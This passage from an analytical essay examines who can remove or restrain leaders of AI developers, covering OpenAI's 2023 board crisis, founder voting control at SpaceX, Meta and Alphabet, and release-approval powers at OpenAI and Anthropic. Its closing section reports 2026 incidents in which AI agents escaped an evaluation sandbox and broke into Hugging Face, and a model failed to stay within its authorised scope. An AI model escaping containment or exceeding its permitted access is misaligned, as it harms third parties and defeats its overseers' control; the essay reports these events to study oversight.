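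Microsoft was an investor without a vote, but it had considerable effective authority. Its offer made the threat to leave believable. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that Nadella had openly backed Altman after the dismissal. At the trial, Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He said that Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire OpenAI's staff only as a contingency. Text messages suggest a more active role. On Sunday, Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that a proposed arrangement for the board would not work. Mint describes another exchange in which Altman, Nadella and other Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board, and Microsoft's chief technology officer vetoed one with a "strong, strong no".

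The best evidence that personal loyalty to Altman mattered is that Brockman and the three researchers left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The letter is weaker evidence. Murati and Sutskever both signed it after criticising Altman to the board, and Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The letter also included complaints about the process and the decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive, so an employee could have signed it without admiring Altman.

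Doubts among the directors explain less of the board's reversal than Sutskever's change of heart might suggest. After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, the board had four members, and the other three could still outvote Sutskever. They do not seem to have wavered much about Altman himself. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that they "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. Altman did write in his texts that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", but they may have been bargaining. Toner and McCauley were still describing their concerns about his truthfulness in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The directors more likely gave in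 because of the consequences of holding out than because they had come to trust him.

### When a dismissal holds

A simple condition helps to compare these explanations. The board should stand firm if *B*, the benefit it sees in the dismissal, is greater than *qL*, where *q* is the chance that staff carry out their threat to leave and *L* is the loss if they do. If *B* is 30 and *L* is 100, the board should stand firm as long as *q* is below 30 per cent.

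But *q* depends on what employees expect each other to do. Few people want to be the only one to resign, or to stay after everyone else has left. The table gives invented values for one employee's position.

| The employee's choice | Most colleagues stay | Most colleagues leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 10 | 2 |
| Leave without a job offer | 4 | 8 |
| Leave with a guaranteed job | 7 | 9 |

Let *p* be the employee's estimate of the chance that most colleagues will leave. Staying is worth 10 − 8*p*. Leaving without a job offer is worth 4 + 4*p*, which is better than staying if *p* is above 50 per cent. Leaving with a guaranteed job is worth 7 + 2*p*, which is better than staying if *p* is above 30 per cent. The job offer therefore makes employees more willing to follow each other out, even if their opinion of the chief executive hasn't changed.

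The board doesn't know *p*, but on the first day it might think that *p* is the same for all employees and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60 per cent. Without a job offer, the chance that *p* is above 50 per cent is 10 ÷ 60, so *q* is about 17 per cent and the board should stand firm. If everyone has a job offer, *q* rises to 30 ÷ 60, or 50 per cent, and the board should give way.

Now suppose a letter circulates and everyone can see hundreds of names on it. The likely range for *p* rises to 20–100 per cent. With the job offer, *q* is now 70 ÷ 80, or about 88 per cent. Even without the offer, *q* would be about 63 per cent, which is still too high for the board.

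The directors might have moved *p* in the other direction. If the interim chief executive and the chief scientist had both defended the decision on the first day, employees might have expected fewer colleagues to leave. With *p* between 0 and 40 per cent and the job offer in place, *q* would be only 25 per cent, and the dismissal would hold. Both people privately supported OpenAI's directors but later signed the letter against them.

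Signatures overstate *q*, though, because signing is much easier than resigning. An employee who would never leave might still sign, hoping that the board would give in and nobody would have to go. Since the board did give in, nobody knows how many of the 750 would have moved to Microsoft.

*L* depends on what the directors are trying to protect. Directors of a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might not count its collapse as a great loss if the staff scattered, and Toner's remark about the mission makes sense on that assumption. But Microsoft was offering to keep the staff together, and they could then have built much the same technology for an ordinary company, outside the nonprofit's control. The offer therefore raised *L* as well as *q*, even for a director who cared nothing about OpenAI's commercial value.

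### An illusory power or a badly used one

Some observers concluded that the board's power had been an illusion. TIME quotes the New York Times as declaring that "AI belongs to the capitalists now." Former directors Toner and McCauley similarly wrote in The Economist in 2024 that, without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of huge profits. On this view, better preparation would have changed little, because the staff would still have had their shares and Microsoft the money to hire them. Toner and McCauley have an interest in this account, since it makes their own handling of the dismissal matter less.

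The other lesson is that the directors had real power and used it badly. OpenAI has an interest in this interpretation, because it blames people who have left rather than the company's governance structure. But Sutskever's testimony supports it, and he was admitting his own mistakes. The dismissal also won some limited concessions, which directors with no effective authority would have struggled to get. Altman returned without his board seat and did not regain it until March 2024. He had to accept an outside review, after which the company tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

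If the board's power was illusory, a new charter or more careful directors would not help much, and anyone who wants a check on an AI developer should look to governments or to the staff and investors who prevailed in 2023. If the power was real but the directors misused it, boards need evidence they have checked, a replacement chief executive who will defend the decision, and a plan for the first day. Stokel-Walker, writing three years after the dismissal, warns that oversight mechanisms may be weaker than they appear and distinguishes the legal right to intervene from actually intervening.

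The evidence for misuse is stronger, because the board's mistakes are well documented and nobody has shown that a competent board would also have lost. A competent board might still have lost, however. Few of the boards in Taylor's study of large American companies are likely to have faced a major investor offering to hire the entire workforce. Good preparation lowers *q*, but at an AI developer *L* may be so large that even a low *q* is too high.

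More evidence could help to separate the two lessons. The times when employees signed the letter would show how quickly support grew and whether Sutskever's signature led many others to sign. If shares were the main motive, employees with little equity should have signed later or at a lower rate than those with a lot, although a 94 per cent signing rate leaves little room for such differences. Microsoft's internal plans would show whether it was ready to employ hundreds of people within days and compensate them for their lost shares. WilmerHale's interview notes might record what staff would have done if the board had given them examples of Altman's conduct.

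A second dismissal at an AI developer would be more informative than any of these, provided the board had documented its reasons and chosen a successor willing to defend them. If the staff still threatened to leave and the directors still gave in, it would be hard to blame the outcome on poor preparation.

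## Leaders whom nobody else can remove

OpenAI's directors had the right to vote to dismiss Sam Altman, though they could not make the dismissal last. The directors of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have no such right over Elon Musk. Entrenchment means arrangements that make a leader hard or impossible to remove. It includes directors' reluctance to remove a leader, which Taylor tried to measure, as well as protections that a company writes into directors' terms, share rights or its charter.

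### Four degrees of entrenchment

The table ranks four forms of entrenchment, from weakest to strongest, by what it takes to remove a leader who wants to stay.

| Form | What removal takes | When the protection ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly board | The directors change their minds, or shareholders elect new ones | At the next annual meeting, if shareholders are determined |
| Staggered terms | Shareholders win two annual elections in a row | About a year after the first lost election |
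| Super-voting shares | The board dismisses the leader, who can then replace the board | When the leader sells enough stock |
| Charter clause reserving dismissal to the leader's own votes | The leader consents | When the leader gives up most of the protected share class |

A successful chief executive can bargain for a friendly board, but its members may still turn against the executive if the news is bad enough. Staggered terms mostly delay removal. In Delaware, shareholders normally cannot remove the directors of a staggered board between elections unless they show cause, such as serious misconduct. A leader who controls the vote through super-voting shares wins every election, so waiting does not help the other shareholders. The directors still have formal authority to dismiss the leader, and for a few days they may have effective authority as well, but a charter clause can take away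 even that.

### How little stock a majority takes

A founder who owns all of a company's ten-vote shares, as in the earlier example, holds a majority of the votes with more than one eleventh of the stock, or about 9.1 per cent. If each super-voting share carries *k* votes, the threshold is 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), so twenty votes a share would lower it to about 4.8 per cent.

The founder needs a larger stake to hold a majority of the votes if other people also own super-voting shares. If each super-voting share carries ten votes and other people's super-voting shares make up a fraction *s* of all the stock, the founder needs more than (1 + 9*s*) ÷ 11 of the stock. If *s* is 5 per cent, that is about 13.2 per cent.

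Super-voting shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them. Each time an early investor sells, *s* falls and the founder's share of the votes rises without the founder buying any. Wang and Binnie, two Reuters reporters, note that this happened at Facebook, where several early holders had super-voting shares when the company listed and power became concentrated as they sold.

### SpaceX

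SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. By the third quarter its AI business was its largest source of revenue, at $7.56 billion out of $14.6 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype* (2026). Part of that figure came from acquisitions and renting out computing capacity.

The best figure for the votes Musk could actually cast after SpaceX's listing is 82.3 per cent, but reports range from about 82 to 85. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, put his voting power at nearly 85 per cent. Most of the range comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its cover gives 82.4 per cent, or 82.3 if the banks running the sale took up their option on extra shares, which SpaceX later announced they had done in full. Its ownership table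 gives 84.4 per cent after the listing and 85.1 before it. The table includes 350 million Class B shares that Musk could obtain by exercising options, and it uses a slightly different count of the shares outstanding.

About a fifth of all the votes at SpaceX come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. Mint reports that he received 1.3 billion Class B shares on condition that the company meets goals such as colonising Mars, which SpaceX called "improbable". He can vote the shares in the meantime. Without them he would still have about 78 per cent of the votes.

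Under the charter, only holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, and he owns more than 90 per cent of Class B. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie, "This provision is not common." He said that boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

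The difference could matter in an emergency. Suppose a founder with 60 per cent of the votes and no such clause hides alarming test results, and the directors find out. They can dismiss the founder that evening and appoint a replacement who halts the release. The founder may elect a new board and return within weeks, but by then staff, customers and regulators will know that the directors thought the matter serious enough to dismiss the founder. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. They could vote to halt a release, but he can remove most of them without giving a reason or calling a meeting.

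The clause would also protect Musk if he held very little stock. Other people hold roughly 480 million Class B shares, about 3.6 per cent of the company's stock. As long as Musk keeps slightly more Class B shares than that, he can elect 51 per cent of the directors and veto his own removal. If his holding fell to about 12 per cent of the stock, he would lose his majority in the general vote, and other shareholders could elect a minority of the board. Nobody can dilute his position within Class B, because SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

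### Lawsuits as a substitute for votes

Shareholders who cannot outvote a leader can sometimes sue. The case over Blue Bell's missing safety reports was a derivative suit, in which a shareholder brings a claim on the company's behalf. SpaceX's bylaws require anyone bringing such a suit to hold, alone or with others, 3 per cent of its shares. SpaceX valued that stake at about $53 billion at the offering price. By contrast, a Tesla shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and won a ruling that cancelled it, but Delaware's Supreme Court later reinstated it.

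Few holders could meet the threshold alone. The filing lists SpaceX's directors, its top executives and every investor known to hold over 5 per cent of a class of voting stock. Apart from Musk, the only person on the list with more than 3 per cent of all the shares is Antonio Gracias, a director whose investment funds hold just under 4 per cent. Smaller investors can combine their holdings, but they would still have to overcome Texas law's presumption that directors acted properly, and prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a similarly serious breach.

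SpaceX's shareholders must first take disputes to the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court. If another court issues a final refusal to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. Press accounts often describe shareholders as bound to arbitration, without noting that it is the fallback. In both places shareholders give up a jury, and they cannot sue as a group unless the company agrees.

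The ban on group claims probably affects small investors most. If a false statement cost 100,000 shareholders $1,000 each, the total loss would be $100 million, but none of them would sensibly spend $50,000 on lawyers to recover $1,000. The arrangement also has a drawback for SpaceX. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* points out that an arbitration award binds only the shareholder who brought the claim, so the company cannot settle with everyone at once.

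It is also hard for shareholders to put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. They must hold 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 per cent, so anyone making a proposal would have to solicit him. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a fall in the price would cost Musk more than any other owner.

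In July 2025 Musk was asking for more votes at Tesla, which has a single share class. He told investors that he wanted enough control to keep the company on a good course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", Mint reports. By that standard, he has too much control at SpaceX.

SpaceX and Tesla may merge. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* names the five directors overseeing the talks, two from SpaceX and three from Tesla. Musk says he is staying out of the discussions because of his conflict of interest. According to International Business Times Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* (2026), he said the deal would need the approval of half of all Tesla's shareholders, including those who do not vote. At SpaceX, he already has enough votes to approve the deal, and he can replace the two directors negotiating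 for the company. If the merged company kept SpaceX's charter, Tesla's shareholders would lose their power to remove him.

### Meta, Alphabet and DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman of Meta. According to the company's 2025 filings, he had about 61 per cent of the votes with less than 15 per cent of the stock. Meta's board can dismiss him, but he can then replace the board. Shareholders regularly propose giving every share one vote. Between 2021 and 2024 the proposal won a little over a quarter of the votes each year, so roughly seven in ten of the votes Zuckerberg did not control went against his wishes.

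Shareholders who could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg restrained him with a lawsuit. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue a class of non-voting stock, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep control. Shareholders sued in Delaware (*In re Facebook Class C Reclassification Litigation*), and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before he was due to testify. An investor with a few hundred shares could join that case, but could not bring a similar one on SpaceX's behalf today.

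Alphabet has three share classes, with ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes, and proposals for equal voting won between 30% and a third of the vote in the same years. Control is looser than at Meta because neither founder has a majority alone, so a serious disagreement between them would give other shareholders the deciding votes. It is also looser because the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder, so the board can dismiss him without a fight over the founders' own jobs.

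Google's founders had this control throughout their company's dispute with DeepMind, the London AI developer that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind spent years negotiating for legal autonomy. In *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's leaders had considered a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review their work. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

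DeepMind's founders had strong views about safety and were valuable to Google as employees, but they had sold the shares that could have given them the legal power to enforce those views. They could only ask for autonomy or leave. Founder control protects the aims of whoever holds the votes, and Hassabis never held them at Google.

### Vision and agency costs

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made the best-known academic defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may believe in a plan that investors cannot judge, because disclosing the evidence would help competitors or because reasonable people disagree about the plan. Investors who could dismiss the founder might stop a good plan too early. If the plan succeeds, founder and investors share the profit in proportion to their stock, so a founder can want control without wanting to exploit anybody.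 Goshen and Hamdani give the example of Henry Ford, who fell out with his early backers because they wanted cars to sell while he was still improving the design.

Suppose a project costs 50 and pays 300 if it works. The founder thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, which makes it worth 120 − 50 = 70. Investors think it has a 10 per cent chance, which makes it worth 30 − 50 = −20, and they would dismiss a founder who insisted on it. Dismissal destroys 70 of value if the founder is right and saves investors 20 if they are right. A founder who expects to be stopped may never start the project, or may choose a duller one that investors can understand.

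The case against founder control rests on agency costs, the losses owners bear when the person running their company pursues other goals. Control that protects a founder with a brilliant plan also protects one who is wrong, lazy or self-dealing, and investors cannot reliably tell them apart. In a 2017 article on perpetual dual-class stock, summarised by National Law Review, Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that the founder's advantage in knowledge fades as the company matures, while the costs of entrenchment grow.

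The founder's incentives can also get worse if his stake shrinks while he keeps control. In *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel warn about a "small-minority controller", who has most of the power and little of the equity. They put Musk's stake at about 40 per cent. If a deal would cost SpaceX 100 and bring him 20 privately, he would bear 40 of the loss and should refuse it. With a 12 per cent stake, he would bear only 12 and so gain from the deal. SpaceX's charter leaves room for such deals because it allows Musk to run competing businesses and to take certain opportunities elsewhere.

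Defenders reply that investors know the terms and can pay less for shares with weak votes, so the founder bears the expected cost when the company lists. This is a reasonable answer for people who choose to buy, but it doesn't help people outside the company who might be harmed by a dangerous model, because the lower share price doesn't compensate them.

A common compromise is a sunset, a date on which all shares get equal voting power unless shareholders vote to extend the arrangement. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX, asked for one within seven years of the listing, but SpaceX did not adopt one. By Goshen and Hamdani's reasoning, a fixed date could end a founder's protection halfway through a project that needs 15 years, but a vote on extending that protection would give the founder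 a chance to show results.

### What the studies found

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, which made up about 6 per cent of all listed companies. At a company with one share class, an insider who owns more stock also has more votes, so researchers cannot separate the effect of having money at stake from the effect of being hard to remove. At the average dual-class company, by contrast, insiders had about 60 per cent of the votes and 40 per cent of the claim on profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes.

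Companies that were already weak might have been more likely to adopt unequal votes. Gompers and colleagues therefore also predicted which companies would have two classes of shares, using facts such as whether a company was named after a person when it listed. The estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, examines how dual-class companies lose value. It compares them by how far insiders' votes exceed their equity. Where the gap was wider, the chief executive received more pay, investors placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held, and capital spending added less to the company's value. Share prices also fell more often when these companies announced an acquisition. All four results fit the agency-cost account, but they are associations, and a founder with unusual plans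 might also make acquisitions that investors misjudge at first.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares the valuations of dual-class companies with those of similar single-class companies in the years after listing. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations relative to their assets. This advantage faded and on average became a discount six to nine years after listing, as the gap between controllers' votes and their equity tended to widen. The finding is the closest to direct support for a sunset clause.

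More recent figures look better for founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who compared technology companies that had listed since 1980 with similar stocks over the three years after each listing. Companies with several share classes returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while those with one class returned 2.4 points less. Cremers and colleagues also found an advantage during those years. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the returns may reflect which companies get such structures more than the structures' effects. The structures have also become more common. Of the American companies that listed in 2025, 41 per cent had more than one share class, against about 10 per cent over the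 previous 45 years.

The studies mostly agree that a founder's extra votes become costly to shareholders as the founder's equity shrinks and the company ages. None of them measures harm to people outside the company. If a founder refused to release a dangerous but profitable model, the share price would fall, and the refusal would look like an agency cost in this research.

### Can a founder protect safety from investors?

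An investor majority has a reason to want a release that earns shareholders 60 even if it costs everyone together 300, but a founder who cannot be outvoted can refuse. Musk has used a version of this argument. According to Mint, he said he needed more votes at Tesla to feel comfortable building AI there, since activist investors might otherwise take the company over, and he testified that he wanted to prevent a disaster like the one in *The Terminator*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, his opponents in the same case, testified that Musk had refused equity in a commercial OpenAI unless he also had control. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who fears what others would do with AI has a reason to want control of it.

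A founder whom investors cannot vote out still has a financial interest in the company. If a delayed release lowered the value of a $2 trillion company by 5 per cent, an owner with 40 per cent would lose $40 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel warn that a controlling founder with little equity is dangerous for investors because profit matters less to that person, but for the same reason such a founder may find it easier to give up profit for safety. Anthropic's founders, whose special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the general vote, have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Whether a smaller stake helps the public depends on what the founder cares about instead of money, which could as easily be fame or winning a race as safety.

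The founder also needs the facts, but employees who bring bad news to a founder whom nobody can dismiss have no one higher to turn to if the founder dislikes it. In the earlier model, *r*, the chance that a removal holds, is zero for everyone else, so only the founder can act on what the employees know.

The founder also depends on investors for money. Investors without effective votes can still decline to buy new stock, and SpaceX described its AI business as capital intensive, with large losses so far. Even with every vote, a founder who halted releases for a year might run short of money for the next model.

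Finally, the founder has to stay committed to safety for as long as the control lasts. Musk was 54 when SpaceX listed. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), Bebchuk and Kastiel ask whether investors can be certain that he will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapable, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the people managing his trusts. The prospectus does not name them, so nobody can assess whether they care about safety.

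A hypothetical example shows how founder control can become less safe over time. Suppose investors would force through a dangerous release 80 per cent of the time, a careful founder never would, and a careless one always would. Founder control is then safer as long as the founder has more than a 20 per cent chance of being careful. If that chance starts at 60 per cent, founder control is much safer at first. But if the chance falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, through changes of heart or succession, it is about 22 per cent after 20 years, when founder control is barely safer, and 13 per cent after 30, when it is less safe than investor control.

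On these numbers, a sunset that hands the votes to investors would be a poor remedy, because investors would still force through four in five dangerous releases. For a safety purpose to outlast its founder, the power to remove a leader who abandons it must belong to someone investors cannot remove for upholding that purpose.

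## Stopping or replacing a process

Overseers who cannot remove a leader may still be able to stop something the leader is doing. They might halt a training run, hold back a release or cancel a rule that lets unsafe models through. These powers are usually easier to use than dismissal.

### How a procedure differs from a person

A board that dismisses a chief executive must find a successor, who may be no better, but it can halt a training run without replacing it. In the earlier example, where an unfit leader could cause a harm of 1,000, dismissal was justified only if the chance that the leader was unfit was above 15 per cent. If a two-week pause in training causes a loss of 5 and would prevent a harm of 1,000, the board should order the pause whenever the chance of that harm is above half a per cent.

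Overseers can also stop only part of a process, or stop it temporarily. They might let training continue but cut the model's internet access, or allow a release to fifty customers instead of millions. A paused training run can resume where it stopped. A board can also suspend a chief executive during an investigation, but staff and investors will remember the suspension even if the investigation clears the person.

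Safety tests are harder to remove than training runs, because if overseers scrap a faulty test, releases go ahead untested unless the overseers also halt them or introduce a better test.

The executives being overseen have usually written the procedure. They chose what to test and which results count as dangerous, so a model may pass only because they set the pass mark low. If overseers can act only when a model fails the company's own test, they are relying on the judgement they are supposed to check.

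### Four powers and the default

Power over a procedure can take four forms, which differ in what happens if the holder does nothing.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | Stop a training run or release | It goes ahead |
| Refuse approval | Withhold consent that the process needs | It does not start |
| Require a change | Order a safeguard, another test or a narrower release | It goes ahead unchanged |
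| Repeal | Cancel or rewrite the rule that governs the process | The rule stays in force |

A committee may have some of these powers without the others. If it can halt releases but cannot change a bad safety threshold, it must intervene each time a new model passes. Repealing the threshold has a more lasting effect, but a committee that can repeal bad rules can also repeal good ones.

The default matters because overseers are busy and often learn of problems late. Suppose a developer prepares 100 releases, of which 5 are dangerous. Its safety committee has time to examine 60 per cent of them and judges 90 per cent of those correctly. If releases go ahead unless the committee stops them, the developer on average releases 5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 2.3 dangerous models and holds back 5.7 safe ones. If releases need the committee's approval, it releases 0.3 dangerous models on average but holds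 back 43.7 safe ones.

Requiring approval therefore prevents 2 dangerous releases but holds back an additional 38 safe ones. The requirement is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The benefit disappears if the committee gives in to pressure and approves everything it had no time to examine, because 2.3 dangerous models would again reach the public.

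The default also affects what executives gain by withholding information. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive withholds facts from a strict board. This tactic works when a release goes ahead unless somebody objects. When a release needs approval, a chief executive who tells the committee nothing won't get it, though a misleading summary might still win approval.

Divided committees show the same effect. If four members split evenly on whether to release a model, the release goes ahead if halting it requires a majority, but waits if approving it requires one.

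### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

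A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and report on its capabilities. If it crosses a threshold, they also report on the planned safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the reports and makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and can accept any remaining risk.
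4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The advisory group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". But it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. Mira Murati's testimony about a skipped safety review concerned a similar question.

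Everyone after the first step depends on the staff who run the tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the team has lost people or independence, the advisory group and the committee may be judging weaker evidence without knowing it.

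OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee of the board in 2024, as the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its strongest power is to require safety measures, which can go as far as stopping a release, even when the model is within the risk limits that would normally allow it. This power appears in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not object to OpenAI's restructuring.

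That last provision lets the committee stop a model even if it has met the standard set by executives, which addresses the problem of executives setting their own standard. The memorandum also bars the committee from considering shareholders' financial interests in its decisions. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

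The memorandum leaves the default less clear. Under the framework, a release that the chief executive approves goes ahead unless the board reverses the decision. But the memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Depending on the contract's terms, each release might need the committee's consent, or it might go ahead unless the committee objects. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, OpenAI has not publicly explained which actions count as safety and security.

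The explicit power to halt covers only releases, not training. The committee's broader responsibilities include model development, so the approval right may extend to training runs, but that also depends on the contract.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than a written power that nobody has used. Still, Not For Private Gain points out that the reasons and dates remain unknown, and a company can easily accept a delay that does it little harm. The testimony doesn't show what would happen if the committee tried to delay a major release for months.

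### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023. Under the May 2025 version, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, much as at OpenAI. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

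Under that version, the board and the trust therefore had a right to information, but a release did not need their approval. This gave them a chance to object in time. A determined board could also have instructed or dismissed the chief executive.

Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic built it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps for planned safety work and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker in November that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for such decisions to go to the board. The trust's power to elect directors is much clearer than any power it has over a particular model.

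OpenAI's committee has a stronger formal position than Anthropic's trust for stopping a release, because it can do so without first replacing anybody. The trust has more control over the board than a committee of directors would have, but the power to halt a release is more useful in an emergency that lasts days.

### The stops of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had earlier chances to stop them. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

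Ending that evaluation did not require a board vote. The people closest to it could have intervened but misjudged the danger. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warnings, but it said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the attack and to early evidence that a new model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards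 sufficient for release.

Both announcements use "we" and do not identify who ordered the pause or the restart. The framework assigns such decisions to the chief executive or a designee, so management probably made them. The committee may have pressed for the pause or approved the restart, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule when it restarted the run. The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says that it put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting. Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI had not added such a standard to the framework and was improvising safeguards as needed. The new requirements may have been strict enough, but OpenAI apparently wrote the standard and judged its own compliance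 within a few weeks. An overseer's approval would have been most valuable at that point.

The next pause came within a month. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Again, OpenAI has not disclosed who ordered the stop.

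OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited this as an example of holding a model back until it meets safety standards. The post says that the advisory group "may" review such determinations and that the committee may oversee them, but it does not establish that either did so here.

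Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. InfoCom (2026), a Greek outlet citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and called the decision independent of any safety incident. It is not publicly clear whether Anthropic's executives, board or trust made these decisions.

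These stops show that developers will sometimes accept delay. OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively, and there is little reason to doubt that. But the stops are weak evidence that anybody could stop a developer whose executives wanted to continue, because executives who pause voluntarily can restart when they choose. Fear of the committee may have influenced them, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing who proposed each pause and who resisted it.

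California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may change later conduct, but it came too late to stop the evaluation that caused the harm.

### Stopping a process within minutes

Part-time directors cannot convene quickly enough to stop an AI agent that is breaking into another company's computers, so somebody on duty needs the authority to act. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity.

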